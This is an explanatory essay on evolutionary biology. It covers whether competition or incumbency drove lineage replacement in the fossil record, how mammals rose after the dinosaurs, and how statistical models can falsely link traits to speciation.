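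Guo and colleagues doubt even this. In the same analysis, brachiopod extinction also "caused" brachiopod origination, so a disaster that hit both groups could explain the whole result. Reitan and Liow later analysed the rates together and found the link again. But in their best model, bivalve extinction also caused brachiopod extinction, which is hard to reconcile with competition.

### How Bayesian models estimate one lineage's effect on another

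Most recent tests, including the one by Guo and colleagues, use a family of Bayesian models. Such a model starts with a range of possible values for each unknown quantity and narrows that range according to how well each value explains the data.

1. The program takes every dated fossil of every species or genus and estimates how readily each group fossilises. From this it estimates when each one really arose and died out, with a margin of error.
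2. It counts how many were alive at each moment, which gives a diversity curve for each lineage.
3. It lets a lineage's extinction rate depend on these curves. A simple version is e₁(t) = E₁ × [1 + g₁₁D₁(t) + g₁₂D₂(t)]. E₁ is the incumbent's baseline rate, D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of incumbent and newcomer species, and g₁₁ and g₁₂ are the effects of one more species of each.
4. A similar equation lets the speciation rate, at which species split into new ones, fall as other lineages grow.
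5. The program tries many thousands of combinations of values and reports which ones fit, including how probable it is that g₁₂ differs from zero. Researchers can add temperature or sea level as rival explanations.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 extinctions per species per million years and g₁₂ is 0.05. Ten newcomer species would raise the rate to 0.3, if we ignore the incumbent's effect on itself. The coefficient can also be negative, since one lineage may benefit from another. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* gives the example of carnivores diversifying when plant-eaters do.

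Guo and colleagues ran a model of this kind on brachiopods and bivalves from the Permian to the Jurassic. Brachiopods produced fewer new genera when bivalves were diverse, as competition would predict, but so did bivalves. The relationship was strong only after mass extinctions and disappeared in quieter times. When Guo and colleagues split the bivalves by way of life, the strong relationship was with burrowing bivalves, although surface-dwelling ones share more food and space with brachiopods. The most likely explanation is a rebound. After a mass extinction, few genera are left and new ones appear quickly, so low diversity and fast origination coincide whether or not the groups are competing.

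They also found that brachiopods went extinct at almost twice the rate of bivalves in the Permian crisis, losing several whole orders. The surviving orders, together with later ones, had returned to their Permian level of diversity by the Middle to Late Jurassic, while living among bivalves. Heat may have delayed the brachiopods' recovery. Bivalves rebounded immediately in the very warm seas after the extinction, while brachiopods took about two million years longer and diversified mainly after the water had cooled. This comparison is less secure than the rest, because *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities* describes the timing of the bivalve recovery as still contentious.

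None of this rules out competition on a smaller scale. In cage experiments that Guo and colleagues cite, more brachiopods died when mussels were present, especially where there were no predators. A larger gap is that their test of causes stops at the end of the Jurassic. They say much of today's difference arose later, when bivalves diversified quickly and brachiopods did not, and they leave open what held the brachiopods back. Harper and Peck (2024), in *The demise of large tropical brachiopods and the Mesozoic marine revolution*, look to predators and grazing animals for an explanation. The evidence against competition is therefore good for the famous switch but much weaker for the following 140 million years.

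The models have limits that better data will not remove. They count species or genera, so an abundant species that severely harms its neighbours counts the same as a rare one that hardly affects them. They can compare only the causes that researchers include. Their results may also depend on the length of time analysed, because a long window can blur a temporary effect and a short one may make noise look like a real effect.

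There is also some doubt that crowding generally slows the formation of new species. *Clade density and the evolution of diversity-dependent diversification* tested this in living land vertebrates by measuring how much each species' range overlaps with those of its relatives. Species with more overlap did not form new species more slowly. But this tested only competition among relatives, and the most convincing fossil case involves animals that are not closely related.

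### Dogs and cats in North America

The dog family, or canids, arose in North America about 40 million years ago and split into three subfamilies. The hesperocyonines died out about 15 million years ago. The borophagines, some of which had bone-cracking jaws, died out about two million years ago. Only the canines survive, including wolves, foxes and domestic dogs.

Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015), in *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, applied a Bayesian model to more than 2,000 fossils of canids and other carnivores. Competition from distantly related but ecologically similar lineages explained the rise and fall of the canid subfamilies better than climate or changes in body size did. Cats strongly reduced the survival of ancient dogs, but there was no sign that dogs reduced the survival of cats. Innovations Report's *Competition from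 the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species* attributes the loss of up to 40 canid species to this competition. The two extinct subfamilies declined both because more of their species died out and because they stopped producing new ones.

The case does well on the first two tests because the animals hunted on the same continent and the model included climate as an alternative explanation. A shared shock also doesn't easily explain an effect that runs in one direction.

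The timing is less certain because sources disagree about when cats arrived. Tiago Quental, one of the four researchers, told Agência FAPESP that they arrived about 20 million years ago, while *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids* puts their arrival closer to 10 million years ago. If the later date is right, cats cannot have driven the hesperocyonines extinct, because they had already died out. That study also notes that researchers have classified fossil canids far more finely than the other carnivores, which makes it hard to compare their body forms species by species.

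Quental said that canines, one group of canids, were apparently unaffected by cats and that new species kept replacing the ones they lost. He and his colleagues assume that ecological differences protected the canines. This would fit the theory of overlap, but it is an explanation after the fact.

A newer test measures competition more directly than species counts do. In *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, Graciotti, Porto and colleagues (2025) estimated which canids lived at the same time, how close together they lived and how similar their teeth and bodies were. New species formed more slowly when competition among canids was stronger, but only early in the family's history, as it was expanding. They found no link between competition and extinction, or between temperature and the rate of either speciation or extinction.

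Quental worked on both studies. The newer one weakens the 2015 claim that competition among the dogs themselves helped drive whole subfamilies extinct. It leaves out cats, so it does not overturn the finding about them.

### Bryozoans, multituberculates and rodents

Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies, many of which spread like a crust over rocks and shells. Where colonies of two species meet, one often grows over the other, and fossils sometimes preserve the overgrowth. Palaeontologists hardly ever have such direct evidence of which competitor won. Cheilostome bryozoans routinely win these encounters against cyclostomes, an older group.

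Cheilostomes also overtook cyclostomes in number of genera. In 2000, Sepkoski, Frank McKinney and Scott Lidgard argued for competitive displacement. Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues revisited the question in *When fossil clades 'compete'* (2021), using 40,190 fossil occurrences from the last 150 million years, more than twice the earlier data. Cheilostomes became the majority within local communities about 85 to 75 million years ago, and had more genera worldwide by about 77 to 69 million years ago.

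If cheilostomes had displaced cyclostomes, bursts of new cheilostome genera should have raised cyclostome extinction or lowered cyclostome origination. Lidgard and colleagues found neither effect, using the same kind of equations as Liow, Reitan and Harnik. The best-supported link was a feedback between the two groups' extinction rates, favoured over no relationship by a factor of 3.9. That is moderate support at best, and because high extinction in one group went with high extinction in the other, a common cause would explain it just as well. The share of cheilostomes in local communities, where overgrowth happens, had no detectable link with any of the global origination or extinction rates.

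The cyclostomes never went into a sustained worldwide decline. They lost their dominance but kept their diversity while the cheilostomes multiplied. The cheilostomes won nearly every fight, yet even over tens of millions of years they did not drive the cyclostomes extinct. Lidgard and colleagues suggest that differences in how the colonies reproduce and settle may let the weaker group avoid many encounters.

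Multituberculates were small mammals, many with rodent-like front teeth, that lived alongside the dinosaurs and survived the end-Cretaceous extinction. They died out about 35 million years ago, after rodents had spread through their range. Benton and Storrs list this replacement among the few that competition might explain, with good reason, since the two groups were similar in teeth and size. But they coexisted for some 20 million years, and rodents reached North America at about the time of a sharp global warming. The case passes the tests of overlap, similar ecology and perhaps order, but has difficulty passing the fourth.

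### Where the balance lies

Palaeontologists chose to retest clams, bryozoans and dogs because competition seemed so plausible there, yet only the dogs provide strong evidence that a newcomer helped to drive an incumbent lineage out. Among other positive results, Fabien Condamine and colleagues reported in 2020 that the rise of flowering plants pushed conifers into decline. On present evidence, though, competitive replacement of whole lineages looks uncommon, and a shock that removes or weakens the incumbent is often the better explanation.

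When competition has a detectable effect, it seems to slow the formation of new species more than it raises extinction. Graciotti and colleagues found this in early canids, and Jablonski reports a similar result for marine invertebrates over the last half-billion years. New genera appeared more slowly when the seas already held many genera, but extinction did not clearly rise. An incumbent group that loses in this way declines because it stops replacing the species it would have lost anyway.

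Fossil evidence is much less informative about rapid competitive replacement. A newcomer that eliminated one closely matched species in a few thousand years would leave almost no trace that these methods could detect, so they provide little evidence of how often that happens.

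## Incumbency and the rise of mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction

Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for about 135 million years, and no mammal known from fossils of that time was larger than a badger. After an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, all dinosaurs except birds died out, and within a million years some mammals weighed as much as wolves. Biologists often use this as the standard case of incumbency, in which dinosaurs held mammals back until the asteroid removed them. That account holds up fairly well for large mammals, but the incumbents that held back small mammals may have been other mammals.

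### How being established protects a lineage

Jablonski defines an incumbency effect as one lineage hindering another because it came first, whether or not it is the better competitor. Stroud and colleagues (2024) describe two ways early arrivals do this, by taking the food and space later arrivals would need or by making the environment less suitable for them. The Lotka-Volterra equations also allow for such an advantage, in the case where the species that is common at the start wins.

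An incumbent lineage has also had a long time to adapt to its way of life, while an outsider has to evolve into it through intermediate forms. A small insect-eater halfway to becoming a leaf-eater, for example, would have teeth that are mediocre for leaves and no longer very good for insects. If nothing else eats leaves, it may do well enough to have descendants with better teeth, but it would probably starve alongside a specialist leaf-eater. *Did incumbency play a role in maintaining boundaries* (2008), a study of ancient brachiopods, uses this inability to evolve into an occupied niche to explain why survivors change so much after mass extinctions.

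Rodents in the Philippines and New Guinea provide something close to a controlled comparison. One lineage reached Luzon after another had diversified there, while the later lineage's closest relatives were the first rodents of their family to reach New Guinea and Australia. Rowsey, Keenan and Jansa (2020), in *Dietary morphology of two island-endemic murid rodent clades*, compared these rodents' jaws and found that the latecomers on Luzon have only part of the range of jaw shapes found in their lineage as a whole, the part that overlaps least with the incumbents' range.

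Incumbency may also help explain why polar seas contain few kinds of clams. *Incumbency, diversity, and latitudinal gradients* (Valentine, Jablonski and colleagues, 2008) argues that food there is so seasonal that each species needs a large share of it, which leaves little for newcomers. If so, the same genera should persist there for a long time. Of 66 genera known from the far north over roughly the last five million years, only three are extinct worldwide and five more have disappeared locally. Farther south, in temperate northern seas, about 12% went extinct worldwide and 8% locally. The Arctic sample is small and the figures are preliminary. Cold alone does not obviously explain the low diversity, because the deep sea is just as cold and has a diverse fauna.

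### Replacement one vacancy at a time

If incumbents are so hard to dislodge, a better-equipped lineage may be unable to replace them until they die out. Rosenzweig and McCord (1991) built a theory on this idea in *Incumbent replacement*. In their theory, a lineage acquires a key adaptation, which improves one function while impairing others less than usual. Its species seldom drive the older ones extinct, but when an older species disappears for some other reason, the new lineage is more likely to produce its replacement. The new lineage can therefore take over no faster than the incumbents die out.

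A toy calculation shows how strict this limit is. Suppose a region always has room for the same number of species, each with the same chance e of dying out in a given period. Let p be the newcomers' share of the species. When a place falls vacant, each newcomer species is w times as likely as each incumbent species to supply the replacement. Then

dp/dt = e × p(1 − p)(w − 1) / [1 + (w − 1)p]

With one extinction per species per million years, newcomers that start with 1% of the species need the following times:

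| Newcomers' advantage w | Time to reach half of all species | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.9 million years | 23 million years |
| 2 | 5.3 million years | 13.8 million years |
| 5 | 1.8 million years | 6.9 million years |
| Unlimited | 0.7 million years | 4.6 million years |

Even newcomers that fill every vacancy need 4.6 million years, because they must wait for vacancies to open. Halving the extinction rate doubles every figure. A mass extinction that removed 70% of species from both lineages would speed up the replacement by only about a million years. A mass extinction can quickly change which lineage dominates only if it removes a larger share of the incumbents' species than of the newcomers'.

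Rosenzweig and McCord use turtles as their example. Early turtles could not pull their heads into their shells, and turtles with flexible necks replaced them four or five times in different parts of the world. The newer turtles fold their necks into an upright S in the north and sideways in the southern continents. Replacement happened as early as the Cretaceous in Eurasia and as late as the last ice ages in mainland Australia. It always took millions of years, and much of the North American replacement happened in a burst during and just after a mass extinction.

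Repeated takeovers are better evidence than a single one, since luck is less likely to favour the same kind of turtle every time. The source of the advantage is less certain. Rosenzweig and McCord stressed protection of the head, but *A Jurassic stem pleurodire sheds light on the functional origin* describes an early turtle that could not pull its neck back far enough to protect its head. Neck retraction may have begun as a way of catching prey in water. Some of the old turtles also lasted a long time. *Surviving the Cretaceous-Paleogene mass extinction event* reports one land-living lineage that came through the asteroid impact in Europe, and another survived in the far south into the last 12,000 years.

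### Mammals before and after the impact

Fossils found in the last few decades show that mammals in the age of dinosaurs included swimmers, diggers, climbers and gliders. One badger-sized predator, *Repenomamus*, died with a young dinosaur in its stomach. But most species weighed less than 100 grams, and the largest known weighed about 14 kilograms. Each group may have kept the other out of its size range. Scientific American's *How Mammals Conquered the World after the Asteroid Apocalypse* credits mammals with keeping dinosaurs from becoming small, and the smallest known adult dinosaurs other than birds weighed about 400 grams.

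The best record of what followed comes from Corral Bluffs in Colorado, which Tyler Lyson and colleagues described in 2019. Just after the impact, the largest mammals there weighed about half a kilogram. Within 100,000 years, the number of mammal species had doubled and the largest were nearly as heavy as any that lived there before the impact. By 300,000 years the maximum weight had roughly tripled, to around 25 kilograms, and by 700,000 years it was close to 50. At first, brain size increased more slowly than body size.

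Mammals usually evolve larger bodies much more slowly than this. In 1998 John Alroy estimated the weights of 1,534 North American fossil species and found that new species were on average 9.1% heavier than older species of the same genus. Going from half a kilogram to 50 kilograms would take about 53 successive increases of that size, or one every 13,000 years at Corral Bluffs. Some of the larger animals may have migrated from elsewhere, which would reduce the number of steps, but Alroy also concluded that the ordinary trend could not account for the sudden increase in maximum size.

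In 2013 Graham Slater asked whether mammal body size had started to evolve faster after the extinction or had only been freed from a constraint. He compared models in which body size wanders at random with models in which it is also pulled back towards a preferred value, as origination rates are in the previous section's equation for clams. The best-fitting model had a pull that ended at the impact. The underlying rate of change was lower afterwards, but sizes could now drift far from where they had started. Release from incumbents should produce this pattern, although the model does not show what caused the pull.

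Other features did evolve faster. In *Eutherians experienced elevated evolutionary rates in the immediate aftermath*, Halliday, Upchurch and Goswami (2016) studied placental mammals, the group that includes humans and most other living mammals, along with their closest extinct relatives. The anatomy of these animals changed about three times as fast in the five million years after the impact as it had before. Fewer than ten placental lineages survived the extinction, so a great deal of later variety came from very few ancestors.

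Benevento, Benson and colleagues (*Early Cenozoic increases in mammal diversity cannot be explained solely by expansion*, 2023) counted mammal species in North America and corrected for uneven collecting. About ten million years after the impact, the continent had roughly six times as many mammal species as before. The number levelled off over the next 20 million years or so but stayed at least five times as high as before the impact. The heaviest land mammals eventually reached about ten tonnes.

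### Were dinosaurs already declining?

If dinosaurs were already dying out, the asteroid matters less and mammals might have taken over without it. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* used the Bayesian models described earlier to date the start of a decline to about 76 million years ago, and linked it to a cooling climate. But counts of dinosaur species depend heavily on where rocks of the right age survive. According to Lloyd, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Dinosaurs and the Cretaceous Terrestrial Revolution*, uneven sampling may explain much of the apparent peak in dinosaur diversity during the Cretaceous. An apparent fall from that peak could also be due to uneven sampling.

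Most evidence about the last dinosaurs comes from the northern Great Plains, so Andrew Flynn and colleagues (2025) studied a site in New Mexico whose age was disputed. The site lacks the thin layer of clay that normally marks the asteroid impact. They dated the youngest crystals in the rock to 66.38 million years ago, according to Science News' *Dinosaurs were thriving before the asteroid hit, new analysis suggests*. A rock cannot be older than the crystals it contains, so the dinosaurs there lived during roughly the last 380,000 years before the impact. The direction of the rock's magnetism fits that date.

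These southern dinosaurs included the long-necked *Alamosaurus* and differed from the *Triceratops* and *Tyrannosaurus* communities farther north at the same time. A count based mainly on the northern sites would therefore miss much of the continent's diversity. In National Geographic's *New evidence reveals dinosaurs were thriving right up to the moment*, Manabu Sakamoto, who led a 2016 study arguing for a long decline, called the new dates an important contribution.

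The New Mexico fossils make a severe dinosaur decline in North America less likely. They do not rule out a slow one, because a lineage can produce new species less often and still have rich communities in some places. Mammals do not appear to have caused either kind of decline. If the decline was real, it lasted about ten million years without a large mammal evolving.

### Which incumbents held mammals back?

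Mammals were already changing before the asteroid struck. Christine Janis and colleagues (2025) examined the ends of small limb bones from western North America, where the joints indicate how an animal moved. The University of Bristol's *Mammals were adapting from life in the trees* reports that more mammals were living on the ground several million years before the impact. Janis thinks changes in vegetation influenced them more than dinosaurs did. Benevento and colleagues likewise connect the somewhat larger bodies and more specialised diets of some late Cretaceous mammals to the spread of flowering plants. So even if dinosaurs kept mammals small, they didn't stop mammals from evolving new habits.

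Brocklehurst, Panciroli and colleagues (2021), in *Mammaliaform extinctions as a driver of the morphological radiation of Cenozoic mammals*, tried to find out what was limiting them. They concentrated on therians, the lineage of marsupials and placentals, which then lived among many older kinds of mammals and near-mammals. For each pair of species, they counted the evolutionary changes that separated the two and measured how different their skeletons had become. When evolution keeps returning to the same few forms, further changes stop adding difference. A curve describes this:

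D = V × P / (K + P)

D is the difference between two species, P is the number of changes separating them, and K sets how quickly the curve bends. V is the ceiling that D approaches. A low ceiling means the species evolved within a narrow range of forms. Brocklehurst and colleagues compared each ceiling with simulations in which features changed at the same rate throughout the tree. The upper three rows and the lower three come from different datasets, so rows are comparable only within each set.

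| Group | Ceiling V | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals and near-mammals outside the therian line, before the impact | 1.11 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Extinct relatives of therians, before the impact | 0.93 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Therians, before the impact | 0.64 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Placentals and close relatives, before the impact | 0.72 | 0.77–0.83 |
| The same, 66 to 61.6 million years ago | 0.74 | 0.76–0.81 |
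| The same, later Paleocene (to 56 million years ago) | 0.85 | 0.82–0.90 |

Dinosaurs explain two features of this pattern poorly. They lived alongside all these mammals, yet only the therians had an unusually low ceiling, and that ceiling rose several million years after the dinosaurs had gone. It also rose, from 0.62 to 0.87, among placentals and their relatives weighing under 100 grams, which were too small to compete much with any dinosaur. Brocklehurst and colleagues therefore argue that older mammal lineages had occupied the available ways of life, and that therians diversified as those lineages declined.

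Multituberculates, the rodent-like mammals of the previous section, are the incumbents most likely to have competed with placentals. In North America they flourished after the impact and began to lose diversity at about the time that placentals diversified. In Asia they almost vanished in the extinction, and according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Other mammals not dinosaurs kept our ancestors down*, the earliest rodents evolved to fill the gap. Rodents later spread to North America, where multituberculates still lived. The extinction in Asia may therefore have given rodents the room to become serious competitors in North America.

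The evidence for this account is suggestive but not decisive. The change in multituberculates could have arisen by chance, and marsupials and their relatives showed no clear shift. One of the four main datasets did not show an unusually low ceiling for therians. The later Paleocene also brought a warmer climate and more productive forests, and Brocklehurst and colleagues accept that these might explain part of the pattern without incumbency. Their results do weaken the idea that the loss of the dinosaurs was enough to explain the rise of mammals.

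Benevento and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from species counts. The number of mammal species above 100 grams increased at once, and the number of large species in one place eventually matched that of dinosaurs before them. The departure of dinosaurs could explain these gains, since dinosaurs had occupied the larger sizes. But after a short dip, the number of species under 100 grams increased about as much. Relief from dinosaur predators is unlikely to explain this increase, because mammalian predators soon replaced the dinosaurs.

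Young dinosaurs might have competed with small mammals. They hatched from eggs and received little care, so members of a single species could pass through many sizes and diets as they grew, using resources that might have supported several mammal species. They would also have competed with any mammal lineage evolving toward intermediate sizes. Benevento and colleagues consider the idea possible but prefer an explanation that combines widespread extinctions, including those of other small mammals, with changes in plants and new traits in placentals.

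On this evidence, dinosaurs probably kept mammals from becoming large, while the limits on small mammals had several causes.

### How dinosaurs became incumbents

Dinosaurs had once been the newcomers. They appeared by about 230 million years ago and shared the land with crurotarsans, a varied group of reptiles that includes the ancestors of crocodiles. An older view held that dinosaurs prevailed over crurotarsans because they moved better or had a more efficient physiology. If so, dinosaurs should have been gaining on them well before the mass extinction at the end of the Triassic, 201 million years ago.

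Brusatte and colleagues (2008), in *Superiority, competition, and opportunism in the evolutionary radiation of dinosaurs*, found no sign of this. They compared 437 skeletal features in 64 species from the two groups. The features evolved equally fast in both, and crurotarsans had about twice the range of body plans. On land, the only crurotarsans to survive the extinction were the lineage leading to crocodiles, and dinosaurs spread into the ecological roles the others had left. Brusatte and colleagues concluded that historical accident mattered more than any general superiority.

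However, a wide range of body plans shows only that a group's species differed from one another. It does not measure how many animals there were or which of them got the food when two met, so it does not prove that the group was competing well. More direct evidence of feeding is more mixed. Qvarnström, Vikberg Wernström and colleagues (2024), in *Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy*, analysed more than 500 pieces of fossil dung, vomit and gut contents from Poland and worked out which animals had eaten what in five successive communities.

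In Poland, many of the dinosaurs' rivals declined millions of years before the end-Triassic extinction. The climate was becoming wetter and the vegetation was changing. *Lisowicia*, one of the last large plant-eaters of the older groups, ate mainly conifers. The plant-eating dinosaurs that later took over ate a much wider range of plants, including some that had burned. Qvarnström and colleagues infer that dinosaurs coped better with the new vegetation, and that both chance and a competitive advantage contributed to their rise, which took about 30 million years.

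A change in the environment removed incumbents and a useful trait helped decide what replaced them, which is close to what Rosenzweig and McCord's theory predicts. But the evidence comes from one region, and some of the plant-eating dinosaurs had evolved elsewhere and moved in when conditions allowed. It is hard to tell whether they would have displaced the older plant-eaters if the vegetation had stayed the same.

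### The dinosaurs that survived

Most kinds of birds died out along with the other dinosaurs. Small bodies probably helped the survivors, as did the ability to eat seeds, which remain edible for years after plants stop growing. There are now roughly 11,000 species of birds and about 6,700 of mammals, so dinosaurs still have more species than mammals.

In most places, however, they lost the role of large land animals to mammals. New Zealand was an exception. When people arrived about 700 years ago, its only native land mammals were bats, and its largest plant-eaters were moas, flightless birds that weighed up to about 200 kilograms.

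## Whether key innovations make lineages dominant

Rosenzweig and McCord credited the spread of the newer turtles to one trait, the flexible neck. Biologists have offered similar explanations for the success of birds (wings), mammals (complex teeth) and many other groups. They call such a trait a key innovation, meaning that it lets a lineage use resources or habitats in a new way. The usual hypothesis is that lineages with the trait reach food or space their relatives cannot use, become numerous there and split into many species.

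This hypothesis combines three effects, each of which can happen without the others: a lineage may enter a new way of life, produce more species than its relatives, or displace incumbents. Flamingos and anteaters differ strikingly from their ancestors, but Jablonski notes that neither group has many species. Conversely, Givnish (2015) points out that some bursts of new species come from geographic isolation or mate choice, without a new way of life. A lineage that lives on food no other lineage was eating may also produce many species without displacing an incumbent.

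Most tests measure only the second effect, because species are easy to count and DNA shows how living species are related.

### One origin gives one data point

Living mammals have both fur and three small bones in the middle ear. They inherited both features from common ancestors, so the thousands of mammal species don't provide thousands of independent pieces of evidence that the features are connected. In 2015 Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed that the standard statistical test for linked traits wrongly treats such species as independent evidence.

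Boyko and Beaulieu (2023), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, repeated the demonstration on 100 simulated trees of 100 species. In each tree they gave two traits to every species on one large branch and to no species elsewhere, as if each trait had evolved once. On average, a model in which the traits influence each other received 92.5% of the statistical support when compared with one in which they do not. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, argue that nearly every method for finding associations across species has the same weakness.

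A claim that a trait produces more species can fail in the same way. An older method avoids the problem by comparing each lineage that evolved the trait with its sister lineage, the closest relatives that lack it. The two lineages are equally old, so a difference in species numbers reflects a difference in how fast they gained or lost species. Each pair counts once, however many species it contains. Even if the trait has no effect, the lineage with the trait will be the larger one about half the time. Five pairs would all point the same way by chance about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵), and six pairs about 3% of the time. Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) explain in *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation* that a trait therefore needs at least six independent origins to meet the usual 5% threshold.

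### How a harmless trait appears to create species

Many celebrated traits arose only once or twice, so there are few origins to compare. In 2007 Maddison and two colleagues introduced BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction), a model that draws more information from each evolutionary tree. In the model, species without the trait split at a rate λ₀ and those with it at a rate λ₁. Each group also has its own extinction rate, and lineages gain or lose the trait at two further rates. Researchers test whether the model fits the tree better when λ₀ and λ₁ can differ than when they must be equal.

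A hypothetical family of lizards shows what can go wrong. About 14 million years ago, its ancestor split into two lineages, and no lineage has died out since. One stayed on the mainland, while the other reached a chain of islands, where populations were often isolated and became separate species. The first island lizard happened to have a striped tail, which gave it no advantage, and all its descendants inherited the stripes.

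| Branch | Species today | Splits | Combined age of all lineages | Splits per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland, plain tails | 4 | 3 | 30 million years | 0.1 |
| Islands, striped tails | 61 | 60 | 200 million years | 0.3 |

For n splits in a combined lineage age of L, the log-likelihood of a rate λ is n ln λ − λL, apart from a constant, and it is highest when λ is n/L. Using separate rates for plain and striped tails raises the total log-likelihood by about 2.4 compared with a single rate of 63/230. The standard likelihood-ratio test uses twice this difference, or 4.9, and a value at least that large would arise only about 3% of the time if the rates were equal. The model therefore favours a link between stripes and speciation. The difference in rates is real, but the islands caused it, and the model has no term for islands. It also treats all 63 splits as evidence about the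 tail pattern, even though the pattern evolved only once.

Rabosky and Goldberg found that this happens with real trees. They took the family tree of 87 living whales and dolphins, in which dolphins have diversified unusually fast, and simulated traits on it that had no effect on speciation. BiSSE wrongly linked the trait to the speciation rate in more than 77% of 400 datasets. On simulated trees of the same size where every lineage split at the same rate, it did so in the expected 5%.

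Rabosky and Goldberg then tested the number of letters in each species' Latin name. In birds, ray-finned fishes, amphibians, and lizards and snakes, they found a significant link between name length and speciation in more than 69% of the trees from each group. For fishes, they found it in 60 of 61 trees.

The lizard example does not explain every false link, because some appeared for traits that changed too often to coincide with one fast branch. Rabosky and Goldberg did not have a full explanation for these, but they suspected that when a trait can change quickly, the living species give little evidence of which ancestors had it. The model could then assign the "fast" version of the trait to whichever parts of the tree split fastest.

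### What hidden-state models corrected

The false links arise because the test compares only two models. One has a single speciation rate for the whole tree, and the other ties differences in rate to the trait. If rates vary for some other reason, both models are wrong, but the second usually fits better. Beaulieu and O'Meara, in *Type I errors, Model rejection, & HiSSE vs. FiSSE*, compare this to the boy who cried wolf being allowed to shout only "wolf" or "no wolf" when his sheep are dying in a snowstorm.

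Their remedy, published in 2016, adds an unobserved factor, or hidden state, that can change the rates. For the lizards, the hidden state could represent the islands. Researchers then compare the trait model with a hidden-state model that allows as many different rates but in which the trait has no effect on them. They attribute the differences in rates to the trait only if the trait model explains the tree better.

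In deliberately difficult simulations with neutral traits, BiSSE had substantial support nearly 80% of the time. Adding one hidden-state alternative reduced this to 1%. With a fuller set of models, some of which combined the trait with hidden states, a trait model was favored about 16% of the time. This is above the 5% target, but Beaulieu and O'Meara say the estimated effects in those cases were too small to matter biologically. The correction also only partly solves the single-origin problem. The teaching chapter *SSE methods* points out that one change in a trait can still be enough to give substantial support to the idea that the trait drives diversification.

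Fossils don't solve the problem either. In *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models*, do Rosario Petrucci, May and Heath (2025) simulated trees in which one trait doubled the speciation rate, but gave BiSSE a neutral trait instead. BiSSE linked the neutral trait to speciation with or without fossils. Fossils made extinction-rate estimates much more accurate, but in some simulations more fossils also produced more false links between neutral traits and extinction. When lineages interbreed, their history is not a simple tree, and a neutral trait may look as if natural selection had held it near a preferred value, according to *Evaluating Phylogenetic Comparative Methods under Reticulate Evolutionary Scenarios* (2026).

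Researchers now often include hidden-state alternatives from the start. *Ecological change and conflict reduction led to a social circulatory system* (2025) included them in its analysis of food sharing in ants, and *The Evolutionary Significance of Leaf Nodulation* (2026) included them for leaf nodules in a group of tropical shrubs. Positive results from before 2015 deserve more suspicion, especially for a trait that arose only once.

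### Traits that evolved many times

The best evidence comes from traits that evolved many times. In 1988 Charles Mitter and colleagues compared 13 lineages of plant-eating insects with their sister lineages, which ate other things. The plant-eaters had more species in 11 of the 13 pairs. If diet made no difference, they would have more species in at least 11 pairs about 1% of the time. Even this method can mislead, because a trait that lineages gain more easily than they lose may seem to increase diversification when it doesn't.

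Mammals provide another example of an innovation that evolved repeatedly, the hypocone. This extra cusp at the back of the upper molars, on the tongue side, makes a triangular tooth squarer and gives it more surface for grinding. John Hunter and Jukka Jernvall reported in 1995 that it had evolved more than 20 times among mammals in the last 66 million years, and they connected it with plant-eating diets and greater diversity. Because it evolved so many times, a single unrelated event is unlikely to explain the pattern. There is also a plausible mechanism, since tough leaves need more grinding than insects do.

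Nectar spurs are hollow tubes on a flower that hold nectar at the far end, where only some pollinators can reach it. Columbines have spurs and about 70 species, while their closest spurless relatives have only a few. In *Detecting the Historical Signature of Key Innovations Using Stochastic Models*, Ree tested whether less time passed between splits in lineages with spurs, and found much stronger support in columbines than earlier tests had. But columbines appear to have gained their spurs once, so even a better analysis of them is mostly evidence about one event. Spurs have also appeared in other plant families, often in lineages with more species than their sisters, and this is stronger evidence.

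Spurs probably increase the number of species by making populations specialise on different pollinators, which stops them from interbreeding. This can happen without spurred plants displacing spurless ones. If a newcomer had eliminated its closest relatives, comparisons of sister lineages would not show it, because researchers would compare the newcomer with its closest surviving relatives instead.

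When a trait has evolved several times, comparing the outcomes can also weaken the case that it makes lineages dominant. Jablonski reports that the extra jaws in the throats of certain bony fishes accompany prolific diversification in some lineages but not others, and that the same is true of multicellularity among organisms with complex cells. Such traits may help only in combination with something else.

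### Should a key innovation be judged by its species?

Some biologists reject the assumption, built into the usual tests, that a key innovation speeds up the production of species. Suppose a group has 200 species on land, and one of its lineages evolves the ability to live in water and produces 20 more there. The water-dwellers may diversify more slowly than their relatives on land, yet the group now has 220 species and a way of life it lacked before. A test based on rates would miss the innovation or even classify it as a failure.

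*The ecology and evolution of key innovations* (Aryeh Miller, James Stroud and Jonathan Losos, 2023) defines key innovations as new features that make major ecological shifts possible. By this definition, bird wings qualify because they gave birds access to new resources, regardless of how many bird species later evolved. Miller and Stroud applied the idea in 2022 to the adhesive toepads of tree-living lizards. Researchers can test whether toepads are a key innovation by checking whether lineages with them moved into the trees, or stayed there, more often than lineages without them.

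*Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, a study of wasps, bees and ants, defends the older definition as a simple first step. A strong link between a trait and faster diversification may show that the trait mattered in a lineage's history, while the absence of a link proves much less. This is a fair case for counting species, but Miller's definition fits the word "innovation" better. Miller's definition also makes the hypothesis easier to support and less informative about incumbents, since a lineage can enter a new way of life without displacing any others.

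### Delays between a trait and its bearers' success

Jablonski and David Bottjer use the term macroevolutionary lag for the gap between a lineage's origin and its later diversification or rise to ecological dominance. Such gaps are common even for traits that should be useful at once, including a warm-blooded metabolism. Wainwright and Price (2016) say that diversification may never follow an innovation, or may have to wait until the climate changes, a competitor disappears or another trait evolves. For example, competition from dinosaurs and older mammal lineages held back later mammals for a long time.

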